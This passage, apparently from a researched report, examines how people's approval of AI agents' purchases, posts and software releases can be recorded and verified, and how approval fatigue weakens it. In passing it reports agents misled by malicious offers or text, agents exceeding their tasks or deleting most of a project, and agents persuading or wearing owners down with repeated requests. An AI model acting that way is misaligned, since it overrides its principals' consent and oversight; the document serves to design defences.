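AP2 and Mastercard also differ in how long permission lasts. AP2 recommends that limits expire as soon as the agent can reasonably finish the task, and its sneaker example allows an hour. Mastercard allows up to 30 days, which suits an agent that watches prices or reorders supplies, but in a month the owner may forget she gave permission.

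Mastercard's specification is clearer than AP2 about which limits programs can enforce. Participants check amounts, payees and shops when the agent makes the purchase. Brand, colour and size are included only for information, so a purchase of red chairs could pass even if the owner asked for black ones, unless the permitted items include only the black model. Like AP2, the specification leaves disputes to others.

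Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, calls AP2 the layer for coordination and Verifiable Intent the layer for evidence. AP2 specifies how the agent, shop and payment companies exchange the user's instructions, while Verifiable Intent lets each of them check what the user approved, with or without AP2. The two overlap somewhat, because AP2's mandates are also signed evidence. Still, a shop could sensibly combine AP2's procedure with Verifiable Intent's requirement that the user's own device sign.

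### The FIDO Alliance's working groups

The FIDO Alliance's existing Payments Technical Working Group, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, is developing specifications for agents' purchases, using AP2 and Verifiable Intent as its starting point. On 28 April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced a new Agentic Authentication Technical Working Group, which deals with how users delegate actions to agents and how services can distinguish the user's own actions from the agent's. Its first chairs came from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, and its vice-chairs from Amazon, Google and Okta.

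Since April, the Alliance has described its plans in the outline of its work and in Kaushik's article, but neither is a specification that a shop could implement. In late August, UCP still referred shops to AP2 0.2 for the rules on mandates. The Alliance's membership is promising, since a standard for purchases is of little use unless the card networks and the large agent companies adopt it. But the same companies would benefit from rules that accept a provider's signature in place of the user's, so whether the Alliance accepts such signatures will greatly affect the value of the evidence.

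### Approving every purchase or approving limits once

Approving every purchase lets the owner see what she is buying and gives her a chance to catch an agent's misunderstanding before it costs her money. She can notice a delivery charge, a bad returns policy or the wrong model of chair. If her own wallet signs, the record contains her approval of that exact purchase.

But the user has to be available when the agent asks for approval. AP2's designers give the examples of shoes that may drop below 100 dollars at any time and concert tickets that sell out quickly. The chance to buy may be gone by the time she answers her phone. People may also stop reading the requests if they get them often.

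Kaushik argues for limits because consent may come well before an agent makes a purchase, and there may be no screen at the moment of payment. Banks and regulators still need to know what the user authorised, what the agent was allowed to do and whether it stayed within those bounds, and they can use signed limits to establish all three. AP2's designers accept that an agent may choose badly or be deceived by a malicious offer, and rely on the limits to bound the loss. The user may well also read one set of limits in the morning more carefully than ten requests during a busy afternoon.

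The main objection to relying on signed limits is that a purchase can meet all of them and still be one the user would have refused. The user's signature approves a class of purchases in advance, and the agent's signature proves only that its key was used to sign for one purchase in that class.

The more purchases a mandate allows, the weaker it is as evidence that the user approved a particular one. In AP2's sneaker example, the user chose the product, the shop and the hour, and left open only the exact price and minute. Evidence that she signed those limits herself would be almost as good as an approval of the purchase. A grocery budget of 300 dollars a month leaves nearly everything open, so a record of it proves little more than that she trusted the agent with that amount.

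Limits therefore seem good enough for the folding chairs, if they name the exact model and somebody other than the agent prevents a second purchase. If the owner also wanted the agent to find a present for the visiting author, limits would be a poor choice for that purchase. A cap of 50 euros and a list of three shops would keep the cost down, but they would not be evidence that she had approved the particular present, so she would do better to look at it before the agent pays.

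## How can approval of a post, a message or another act be shown?

Mandates have fields for prices, payees and items, so they don't suit the bookshop's post about the reading. Reddit, a discussion site known for anonymity, has begun to check whether some of its accounts have people behind them. This check is a useful starting point because the company openly says that the check proves little.

### Reddit's check on accounts

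Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced the check on 25 March 2026, according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026). It applies only to accounts that behave like software, for example by posting unusually fast. Huffman expects such cases to be rare. An account that fails may face restrictions, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*.

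For now, users can pass Reddit's check with a passkey or Face ID. Reddit is also considering outside services such as World ID, which can use an iris scan to establish that someone is human. It treats government ID as a last resort, for countries such as the UK and Australia that require it.

Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods* quotes Reddit as saying that a passkey shows only that "a human probably did something". Reddit adds that a passkey doesn't prove individuality, so one person could pass the check for several accounts. "Probably" is accurate because the user-presence flag is only the authenticator's own report. In an interview covered in Biometric Update's *Reddit CEO weighs biometrics, passkeys for proof of personhood*, Huffman said he wanted to know whether a human was using Reddit at that moment, whatever tools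 they used. Reddit therefore still allows people to post AI-written text.

The main change since then came on 29 October 2026, when Huffman announced that Reddit would become a "primarily logged-in experience" (McKay, *Reddit Will Force Users to Log In Soon*, 2026). More readers will need accounts, but a login is no better evidence of approval on Reddit than at the bank. X has a similar test, which asks accounts that it flags to prove they are human (MediaPost, *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness*, 2026).

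Suppose the bookshop's social platform used Reddit's check. The agent answers customers' questions so quickly that the platform flags the account, and at 10:00 the owner passes the check with her fingerprint. At 10:05 the agent wrongly posts that the reading starts at seven instead of eight. The platform has evidence that somebody was there at 10:00, but no evidence that anybody read that post or the earlier ones that got the account flagged.

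Reddit's new "[App]" label, which marks accounts that use automation in permitted ways, doesn't show whether a person approved a particular post either. The owner of a labelled account might approve every post, and an account without the label might publish posts that nobody has read.

### Checking each post

To obtain approval of the post itself, the platform would have to hold the agent's finished text and photograph without publishing them. It would put a digest of the post and a one-time number in a passkey challenge, and show the owner the whole post on a screen that the agent can't alter. If she approved, the platform would publish the copy it had held, so the agent couldn't substitute another. While waiting for her answer, the agent could do other work, as in the phone approvals that Auth0's *Secure Human in the Loop Interactions for AI Agents* describes.

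The platform would need to resize the photograph before computing the digest, because resizing changes the digest. A later edit would need its own approval, which should identify the post being replaced. Otherwise the owner could approve a harmless announcement and the agent could later rewrite it under the same approval.

The person who wants proof that a message was approved may be its recipient, who uses a different email provider from the owner and took no part in the approval. The evidence therefore has to be sent with the message, and the recipient has to be able to check it without relying on the owner's provider. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) audited ten toolkits for building agents in October 2026 and found none that produces an approval record an outsider could verify.

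### What an approval receipt contains

Schrock's proposed approval receipts are meant to fill this gap. The August 2026 revision of the draft is still an individual proposal, not an IETF standard. For the bookshop's post, a receipt would begin with two records.

The first record describes the action: publishing this text and photograph from the shop's account, at the request of this agent. The second, called the context, sets the terms of the approval. It contains the digest of the first record and says who should approve, for which service, under which rules and by when:

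action digest = digest(action)

context digest = digest(action digest, rules digest, service, approver, one-time number, expiry time, other fields)

The owner's phone displays the action, and her passkey signs with the context digest as its challenge. In the strongest version, the service must require user verification and the key must stay on the owner's device. Schrock also permits software keys, which the receipt labels as lower assurance.

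Each part of the context prevents a particular misuse. The context names the service, so another platform can't accept the same approval. It also contains a digest of the rules, so an approval the owner gave when the shop required one signature doesn't count once the shop requires two. If two people have to approve, each signs a separate context for the same action, and neither can be the agent that requested it.

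The agent can add its reason for asking, for example that the action is irreversible or unfamiliar, and up to 280 characters of explanation. The owner's signature covers this text too, so the receipt preserves what the agent told her. Because the agent might use the explanation to talk her into approving, Schrock requires the phone to show it as plain text, separately from the description of the action, and to label it as an unverified claim.

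If the owner refuses, her device signs the refusal. If the post appears anyway, the signed refusal gives her evidence beyond her own word that she said no.

### How a receipt is used up

An approval ends when the service uses it, the owner refuses, or it expires. None of these can be undone. The platform must reject a second attempt to use the same approval, as the bank does with its one-time numbers.

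Schrock's example is a $2.4 million bank transfer that needs two approvers. One of them signs about three and a half minutes after the request, and the system records the approval as used 22 seconds later.

A platform can limit an approval to one use only if its publishing systems share a record of which approvals have been used. Without that record, two systems could each accept the same approval and publish the post twice. Nobody can tell from a copy of the receipt whether this has happened, so the platform has to prevent it while online.

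### How an outsider checks a receipt offline

A year later, an author who didn't like the announcement might ask whether the owner had really approved it. The author's lawyer could check the receipt without contacting the platform or the agent's operator. She would need the public key of the log that recorded the receipt, and either the owner's public key or a trusted directory of approvers' keys. She must get these from a source she trusts, not from whoever gave her the receipt. Then she would:

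1. Recompute the action digest from the post in the receipt.
2. Recompute the context digest and confirm that the context contains the action digest.
3. Verify the passkey signature and confirm that the owner's key was valid when the request was made.
4. Confirm that enough different people signed and that the agent was not among them.
5. Confirm that the receipt is in the log.
6. Confirm that the signature and the use of the approval fall within the time limit.

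The fifth step uses a structure called a Merkle tree. The log combines the digests of all its receipts in pairs and computes a new digest for each pair. It repeats this until one digest remains, called the root, which the log's operator signs. The receipt includes the neighbouring digests that the lawyer needs to recompute the root. In Schrock's example, the log holds 90,210 receipts, and the lawyer needs at most 17 neighbouring digests. If someone altered the receipt, the recomputed root would not match the signed one.

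These checks show that the evidence was valid when the service used the approval, but not what happened afterwards. If the owner reported her key stolen an hour later, the receipt would still pass, and the lawyer would need to go online to find out about the report. Schrock recommends that independent parties compare the signed roots to catch an operator that signs conflicting versions of the log.

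The strength of the system also depends on who checks the approval before the action. In the strongest arrangement, the platform refuses to publish a post without approval. If the platform doesn't take part, a program between the agent and the shop's account can hold each post until the owner signs. This protects her from the agent's mistakes, but anyone who controls the program can bypass it. In the weakest arrangement, receipts are only a record, and the agent can act without them. Schrock requires developers to declare which arrangement they use, which is sensible because a receipt can look equally convincing in all three.

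The evidence that the format works comes from software tests. Schrock's three programs for verifying receipts give the same results on the published tests, but all three come from one project. A fourth program, written separately, passed 164 tests in July 2026, before the latest revisions.

### World's package for agents

World, a project that Sam Altman co-founded, starts from proof that someone is human and adds approval of an action. Its World ID has three levels of verification (a selfie, a government document, or an iris scan at a device called an orb), and each company chooses the level it requires, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). Okta and Vercel are working with World on tools to show that a human approved an action, and DocuSign is testing World ID for digital signatures.

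Worldcoin's *Human in the loop* describes a free package that developers can add to an agent:

1. The agent asks for approval and supplies a summary of what it wants to do.
2. The program pauses and opens a World ID request on the user's screen.
3. The user completes the check, which produces a proof tied to a text called the action string.
4. The program sends the proof to World's server for checking, and the agent continues.

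The action string determines what the proof covers. By default, it is the unique identifier of the agent's request for approval, which ties the proof to that request but contains nothing about the post. An outsider would have to trust the developer's database to find out what the owner approved. Developers can choose their own string, and a careful developer would build it from a digest of the full post and a one-time number.

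Another weakness of World's sample application, which books flights, is that it relies on the language model to follow an instruction to ask for approval before booking. Language models don't always follow instructions, so it would be safer if the booking tool refused to run without a valid proof.

The package also requires only that the approver be a verified human. The bookshop's developer would still have to make sure that this person was the owner and not, for instance, a customer with a World ID. The distinction hardly matters to a platform that mainly wants to keep out bots, but it matters a great deal if somebody later asks who approved the post.

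World's AgentKit provides weaker evidence that a person approved a particular action. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* describes how a verified human can delegate a World ID to an agent, which can then show that a person stands behind it. This helps against swarms of anonymous bots, but like an access token, it doesn't show that the person approved the agent's next post. A community plugin for the agent program OpenClaw, still in beta, comes closer because it pauses selected tools until someone supplies a World-backed proof. But the plugin can also accept one approval for a whole session (OpenClaw, 2026), and the proof is then only weak evidence that the person approved any particular post.

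### The Agent Authenticator

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, a design from November 2026, gives the agent and the person separate keys. The agent's key is kept in secure hardware controlled by the authenticator, a separate program that the language model can't alter.

When the agent wants to publish the post, the authenticator writes a record containing the platform's web address, a fresh challenge from the platform, the action and a digest of the owner's standing limits. The address comes from the software that runs the agent, not from the model, so a model misled by malicious text can't choose where the signature will be valid. If the limits require approval for posting, the authenticator sends a summary to the owner's phone. Her passkey signs a digest of the record, and the agent's key signs as well.

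The platform can therefore identify both the agent that made the request and whose passkey was used to approve it. Schrock's receipt can also name the agent, but that name is unverified. In Ganesan's design, the platform then gives the agent a short-lived access token, which the platform would have to limit to the approved post.

The owner has to trust the authenticator to summarise the post correctly, which is still better than trusting the agent's summary. Ganesan also acknowledges that on most desktop computers, the authenticator can't be certain which program is asking it to sign, and that an administrator could defeat its checks. Nobody has yet measured how well the design works or whether people read the summaries.

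| Method | What the person's response covers | Who can check it later | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit's account check | The account at one moment | Reddit | Announced in March 2026 |
| World's package with default settings | One numbered request from the agent | The developer, through World's server | Available to developers |
| Schrock's receipt | One exact action at one service | Anyone with the receipt and the trusted keys | Draft with test software |
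| Agent Authenticator | One exact action by one agent at one service | The platform, and anyone to whom it gives the signed record and keys | Design only |

### Publishing a software package

Software registries, the sites from which programmers download packages of code, faced a similar problem before AI agents arrived. One bad release can reach many computers before anyone notices. In 2017 npm, the main registry for JavaScript, began letting maintainers require a one-time code for every release as well as for login.

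An authenticator app on the maintainer's phone computes such a code from a stored secret and the time, so the code is the same whichever package she is publishing. It is evidence that somebody with the secret was involved at that moment, which is more than a stored access token provides, but it isn't tied to the contents of the release.

In practice, it matters whether publishing requires a token or a fresh confirmation. Ganesan describes a worm, Shai-Hulud, that stole npm and GitHub tokens in 2025 and 2026 and published itself in packages that its victims maintained. The stolen tokens were long-lived and worked from any machine. Ganesan expects that the Agent Authenticator would have blocked the worm by requiring a person to approve every publication, but bases this judgement on incident reports rather than a test.

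Ganesan's proposal builds on trusted publishing, in which a registry accepts releases from a particular automated build system and the maintainer doesn't have to store a token. That shows where a release came from, but the build system can run without anyone watching. Ganesan would add the maintainer's approval of each release.

An approval is easy to bind to a package because the package is a fixed file with one digest, but a package is much harder for a person to review. The bookshop owner can read her whole post in a minute, whereas a maintainer may face thousands of lines of code. The maintainer's approval screen should at least show the package name, the version and what has changed since the last release. Even then, her signature would be better evidence that she meant to publish that file than that she knew everything in it.

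### What a signed approval costs in privacy

The shop's announcement already carries the shop's name, so a receipt reveals little. But if the owner also writes about her landlord under a pseudonym on a local forum, a receipt that names her as the approver would connect her to those posts. If it leaked, anyone with the right public keys could verify the connection, and she couldn't plausibly claim it was made up. The recipient of a private message could show the receipt to others as proof of what she had approved.

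Receipts also last a long time, and the agent's explanation may contain details of a conversation that the owner never meant to share. Schrock advises developers to use standard reasons instead of free text where possible. Sensitive details can appear as digests, with random data mixed in so that nobody can find a short value by trying every possibility. The platform can then store less information in readable form. The owner can reveal the details if a dispute arises, but she can also withhold them if they would count against her.

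Separate keys for each site reduce the risk of linking. Passkeys already work this way, so the forum and the social platform can't tell from the public keys alone that they have the same user. Ganesan gives agents separate keys for the same reason, but points out that hardware attestations can still link those keys. Sending only a general security level instead of the full attestation helps, though he considers this a partial solution.

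A separate key still lets the forum show that the same account holder approved two posts, and ban her. Outsiders can't learn her name from the key alone, so if the landlord sues, he needs the forum's registration records or some other evidence to identify her. This is a reasonable compromise for most pseudonymous sites, because it keeps some accountability without publishing everyone's identity.

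With anonymous credentials, an issuer checks something about a person, such as that she is human, and gives her a credential. She can later prove to a site that she has one without revealing which one, and in the strongest designs two proofs can't be linked. Belshaw's *Anonymous credentials for the web (no, not those kind)* discusses a Mozilla post that proposes credentials of this general kind for people whose private browsing makes websites mistake them for bots.

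A fully anonymous proof that covers a post's digest could show that some verified human approved the post. But the forum couldn't tell whether that human owned the account, so the proof wouldn't contradict an owner who denied approving the post. The forum also couldn't recognise a person it had banned. Some designs give each person a fixed pseudonym at each site, so the forum can enforce a ban without learning the person's name. Others let a trusted party uncover the identity behind a proof, which helps the landlord pursue a genuine claim but exposes every user if that party is careless or dishonest.

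For the forum, a pseudonym that works only there seems the best choice. The proof for the bookshop's announcement needs to identify the shop, because the shop wants readers to know that the post is its own.

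## How much does repeated asking weaken an approval?

A signed receipt for the bookshop's post looks the same whether it was the owner's first approval of the day or her sixtieth. It is also equally good evidence that her key signed and that the signature covers this exact post. But by the sixtieth request she may have stopped reading, in which case the last of the six claims, that the person considered the action, is probably false. This decline in attention is called confirmation fatigue.

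Researchers study the effect of repeated asking by measuring how often people approve something they should have refused. Much of the recent evidence comes from coding agents, which ask for permission far more often than an agent that pays a shop's bills.

### Anthropic's experiment with a dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) describes an experiment in which the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and answered permission prompts, the requests for approval that a coding agent shows before it runs a command. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered.

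Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it could do no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command and the other 910 approved it. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who saw the command early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

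The obvious explanation for the fall is that testers paid less attention as the prompts went on. But the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start, since someone who approves everything immediately gets through more prompts. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group or how it chose when to show the false prompt, so the size of the fall is less certain than the overall figure. Even early in the session, about five testers in six approved the command, which repetition within the session can't explain.

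The setting may have made the testers careless. They weren't working on their own projects, had no files of their own to lose, and could reasonably assume that the organisers had protected the computers. Developers would probably look harder at a command that might delete a year of their own work. But people often take more care than usual when they know someone is evaluating them, and a clearly dangerous command should be easier to catch than a subtle mistake, such as a payment to the wrong firm.

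Anthropic also had a product to promote. It published the experiment to explain why an automated check would replace manual approval as the default in Claude Code. It reports that this check blocked 89% of the same commands. A poor result for the human reviewers helped the company's case, though that is no reason to doubt the count. In an earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic conceded that the automated check was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. The experiment measured typical testers, few of whom seem to have reviewed that carefully.

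### Approvals on real projects

In Anthropic's usage data, which come from people working on their own projects, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in the company's earlier article. This rate alone doesn't prove that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97 of every 100 commands were harmless. Anthropic accepts that most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

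Users approve almost every command, but when Claude Code shows them a plan for the whole task and asks whether to go ahead, they reject it 39% of the time. Many of the rejected plans were probably harmless, because a user may reject a plan to get a better one. But someone who rejects a plan has very likely read at least part of it. Users can evidently push back when asked about something they can judge and care about.

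Many users have arranged to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for Bash, a program that runs typed commands. Commands that match such a rule run without a prompt. According to Anthropic, 5% allow every command. Another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as broad, because a Python program can do nearly anything. The share of users with allow-rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. 62% of users had at some point switched off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for Bash, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

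An action that runs under one of these rules has only a standing permission, perhaps months old, which the user may have given just to dismiss an interruption. Readers can't tell this from a log that lists the action as "approved". If the bookshop owner had clicked "don't ask again" on a small payment in March, the operator's record of the printer's payment in June should cite that click and its date.

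### Measuring what an approval is worth

Suppose an outsider wants to know whether the owner really wanted a payment, and the only evidence is that she approved it. If she approves unwanted payments just as readily as wanted ones, her approval is worthless for this purpose. The useful quantity is therefore a ratio:

weight of an approval = chance of approval if the action is acceptable / chance of approval if it is not

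Statisticians call this a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 10 means people are ten times as likely to approve an acceptable action as an unacceptable one. If the ratio is 1, the outsider learns nothing from the approval about what the approver wanted.

With Anthropic's figures, users approve 97% of ordinary prompts and testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous ones:

0.97 / 0.864 = about 1.1

Anthropic does not publish this ratio. It is a rough calculation from two of the company's figures, and it depends on three assumptions:

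- It treats the 97% as the approval rate for acceptable actions, although some of those prompts must have been for actions the user should have refused. The error is small, because even if users approved every acceptable action, the ratio would rise only to 1.16.
- It combines developers on their own projects with paid testers in a test environment. This matters more. If developers caught half of the dangerous commands in their own work, the ratio would be about 1.9.
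- It equates "clearly dangerous" with "unacceptable to this person". A harmless post can be unwelcome, and a developer may sometimes want to run a risky command.

A ratio of 1.1 is weak evidence. Suppose nine in ten of the agent's requests are for things the owner wants. Before she answers, the odds that a particular request is acceptable are 9 to 1. Her approval raises them to about 10 to 1, which increases an outsider's confidence from 90% to 91%.

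The ratio can never exceed 1 divided by the share of unacceptable actions that people approve. For it to reach 10, people must refuse at least nine in ten unacceptable actions, even if they approve every acceptable one. A service that wants its approvals to count as evidence should therefore test how often its customers refuse unacceptable actions. The overall approval rate is much easier to collect, but it doesn't measure this.

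Under the same assumptions, a refusal is stronger evidence than an approval. People refuse about 3% of ordinary prompts and 13.6% of dangerous ones, so a refusal is roughly 4.5 times as likely when the action is dangerous. In the example above, a refusal would raise the chance that the request was unacceptable from one in ten to about one in three.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides figures for a second estimate, from people outside the software industry. The participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. It attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its tasks and seven went beyond them. One group of 34 people had to approve or deny every action, which the assistant described in plain language. They approved 94.1% of the necessary actions and 40.3% of the others,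 a ratio of about 2.3.

| Who approved | Acceptable actions approved | Unacceptable actions approved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, early in a session | 97% (from usage data) | About 83% | About 1.2 |
| Anthropic's testers, overall | 97% (from usage data) | 86.4% | About 1.1 |
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more prompts | 97% (from usage data) | About 95% | About 1.0 |
| Yan's group that approved every action | 94.1% | 40.3% | About 2.3 |

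Plain language, the small number of prompts and the kinds of action may each explain part of the difference between the two studies. Approvals in Yan's study also varied widely by action. Of the 34 participants, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but few people would mind. Only 11 let it buy a 25-dollar lounge pass, and only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Yan counts all of these actions as going too far because they weren't part of the task, although some participants may have been glad of them. The true ratio for actions people would regret may therefore be higher than 2.3, at least when the prompt is clear and people have seen only a few prompts.

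A low ratio weakens only the evidence of what the owner wanted. If her agent sent her dozens of requests that day, the bank can't safely conclude from her approval of 480 euros that she would have refused 4,800.

### Prompts that people cannot judge

Paying attention to an approval prompt helps only if the prompt contains something the person can assess. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of AI agents that damaged or leaked files or could have done so. Problems with the user's review of the agent's actions contributed to 105 of these cases. In 80 cases the user had set the agent to approve actions automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative. A few cases involved both.

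One of their examples is a prompt to run a file called setup.py. The request looks routine because many projects have a file with that name, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run, and the prompt doesn't show that code. In another, a user asked an agent to replace one word in a file. The prompt showed a dense line of commands that checked whether the file existed, changed the word and searched for the result. It also included an option to stop asking about the editing command in future. A user who chose that option would also have permitted later edits to other files.

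*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in use show a raw command on a single line, the least informative of the common forms. A user who can't read the command approves it without knowing what it does, as Bybit's signers did. Some products show even less and ask only "Allow this action?" According to the same paper, "always allow" options reduce fatigue by silently widening what the agent may do.

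Automatic approval often begins as a sensible response to too many prompts. Zhong and colleagues attribute it to the prospect of answering hundreds in a session. In one of their cases, a user turned off deletion protection so that an agent could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project, although the user had at most approved the clean-up.

The 290 reports can't show how often any of this happens, because people report things that went wrong, not bad commands they noticed and refused. Most cases also had other causes, including mistakes by the language model and gaps in the agent's safeguards, so better prompts would have prevented only some of them.

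### What software practitioners say they do

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, who could choose more than one answer, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

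These are self-reports, and they probably make people look more careful than they are. Nearly half say they read carefully, but fewer than one in seven of Anthropic's testers caught a clearly dangerous command. The two groups are different, and some testers may have read the command and thought it harmless in a test environment. Still, a service shouldn't rely on a customer's later statement that she always checks before approving.

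In interviews, practitioners gave several reasons for reviewing less carefully. One had worried about permissions at first, but the requests were so similar that "I stopped caring". Another said the agent needed a click every ten seconds, so reading everything defeated the purpose of a fast tool. A third, with three hours left before a deadline, wouldn't read anything and would only test whether the result worked.

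People stay more careful with some requests than with others. In the survey, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so for requests they did not expect. That is a reasonable way to use limited attention, but it works only if the prompt makes clear that the request is unusual. One interviewee approved an action and then saw the agent do something different from what they had expected.

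Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline and should not count as a stable preference. If the bookshop owner has approved 30 payments in a row, an agent that learns from past decisions might infer that she no longer needs to see payments of that kind. The inference would be sound if she had read all 30 requests, but after the first ten she may have been approving them only to clear her screen. When the ratio is close to 1, even a long series of approvals is weak evidence of what she wants, particularly since the same habit probably produced most of them.

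### Habituation before AI agents

In psychology, habituation is a weaker response to something after repeated exposure to it. Researchers studied habituation to computer warnings long before AI agents began asking for permission.

*Trained to accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) reports a field experiment in which 80,000 users of an online privacy tool saw consent dialogs that varied in wording and appearance. Polite requests and buttons that presented the decision as voluntary made people less likely to agree. The more the dialog resembled a licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it without thinking, presumably because installing software had taught them that they must accept such terms to continue. Habits that people acquired elsewhere can therefore weaken an approval. If the bank's screen looks like a cookie notice, the owner may dismiss it like one the first time she sees it.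 This could also help explain why most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session.

Habituation to warnings starts quickly. An abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* reports that brain imaging showed a dramatic drop in activity in the brain's visual processing areas after only the second exposure to a warning, with further drops after that. Weaker brain activity doesn't necessarily lead to worse decisions, so later work also measured what people did.

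For *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues first scanned participants' brains and tracked their eyes over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings fell during each session and only partly recovered overnight, so it declined over the week. The researchers then ran a three-week field experiment in which 102 students installed three apps on their own phones every weekday. Before each installation, the students saw a list of the permissions the app requested. They had been told to reject any app that requested one of four dangerous permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card or deleting their photos, and had passed a quiz on these.

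At the start, the students rejected 87% of the dangerous apps. After three weeks, those whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing in appearance rejected 76%. In the researchers' statistical model, each additional unchanging warning reduced the odds of a rejection by about 2.7%, which compounds to a reduction of about 85% over the roughly 70 warnings that an average student saw.

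Assuming the students accepted every safe app, the ratio for their approvals was 7.7 at the start, when they accepted only 13% of the dangerous apps. Three weeks later, it was 2.2 for students whose warnings did not change. The students had seen fewer than five warnings a day, so an approval can lose most of its value as evidence even at a rate of asking that many people would find tolerable. Impatience may explain some of the decline, since students who rejected an app had to find another.

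Vance and colleagues also review earlier laboratory and online work. In a 2013 experiment, participants saw a dialog many times in quick succession, and only 14% immediately noticed when its text changed. In another experiment, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed to a third. A 2009 study found that people remembered how they had answered earlier warnings and gave the same answer to new ones, even when the risk was different. This mistake is easy to make with an agent's prompts, because a request to delete a temporary file can look almost identical to a request to delete the accounts.

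When people get messages about events that carry no real risk, they come to see all such messages as unimportant and ignore the necessary ones too. According to *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* (2022), more than 95% of participants expected services to notify them about logins, but over 90% didn't want a notification every time. An agent that asks the bookshop owner to approve each postage stamp may similarly weaken her approval of the printer's bill.

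### Login requests that wear people down

Attackers have exploited confirmation fatigue in login systems. Many companies send a request to an employee's phone after someone enters the right password, and the employee taps "Approve" to finish logging in. CISA's *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from the US cybersecurity agency, describes attackers who already have the password and trigger request after request. Some people eventually approve one by accident or to make the requests stop, and others assume one must be genuine. DomainTools, citing Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, says 14% of social engineering incidents involved this method.

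About 1% of users accept a simple request to approve a login they didn't start the first time they receive one, according to Microsoft studies reported in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (Weinert, 2022). In a company with 1,000 employees, that would be about ten people.

For an individual approval, though, 1% is a very good result. If people nearly always approve their own logins, the ratio for a first request is close to 100, compared with 1.1 for the coding agents. This is probably because someone who isn't logging in knows at once that the request isn't hers. An agent, however, works while its owner is doing something else, and nearly all of its requests arrive unprompted. She can't reject one just because she didn't expect it, so she has to read it.

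CISA recommends number matching as an interim remedy. The user has to copy a number from the login screen into the phone, and someone who isn't at that screen doesn't know the number. According to Weinert, number matching and extra details about the login together eliminated these attacks in Microsoft's studies of its customers. Number matching is harder to use for an agent's request, because the owner usually isn't looking at the agent's screen. Asking her for a PIN would not replace it. Weinert counts entering a PIN as a simple approval too, because the user doesn't need to know anything about the login to do it.

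The pattern of requests also affects how strong an approval is as evidence. An agent may wear its owner down without malice by slightly rewording a refused request and trying again. If she refuses a payment four times and approves it the fifth time, a receipt for the fifth answer alone looks like ordinary consent. A service should therefore keep the refusals and unanswered requests with the approval. It could also make the agent wait, or explain what has changed, before repeating a refused request.

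### Three causes that call for different remedies

Habituation, poor understanding and time pressure can all lead people to approve a request carelessly. A service that wants stronger approvals has to know which of these is the cause, because a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Habituation grows with the number of requests. It shows up as a refusal rate that starts reasonably high and then falls, as it did among the students who installed apps. Asking less often, leaving breaks between requests and varying how warnings look all help. But an agent that asks less often has to take some actions without approval, so the service needs sensible limits or some automated review for those actions.

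Poor understanding is a problem from the first request. The students began at 87% because they knew which four permissions to look for, while Anthropic's testers had no such list and began at about 17%. The settings differ too much for a direct comparison, but the gap suggests that fatigue is only part of the problem with coding agents. If the 17% figure is accurate, testers who never tired would still have approved about five in six of the dangerous commands. Fewer prompts won't help someone who can't tell what a command does. That person needs a description of its effect, such as "permanently deletes 214 photographs", from a source that the agent can't falsify.

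People who are short of time, for example because a customer is waiting, may approve a request unread even if it is the only one they have seen and they would understand it perfectly well. Changing the prompt's colour or wording doesn't give them more time. It helps if the request can wait until the evening without the agent abandoning its task, or if they can undo the action. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether an action is reversible, so that people can save their attention for the ones that aren't.

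The bookshop owner could easily face all three on a busy Saturday. Her agent has sent 40 requests since the morning, the latest would change the account's access settings in a way she doesn't understand, and customers are queuing at the till. An outsider could judge her approval much better if the record included, as well as her signature, the number of earlier requests that day, the words on her screen and the seconds she took to answer.

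## What makes people check before they approve?

A service can control what the bookshop owner's screen shows when it asks for her approval, though not how busy she is. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much difference the screen's contents make.

### Showing what an action would complete

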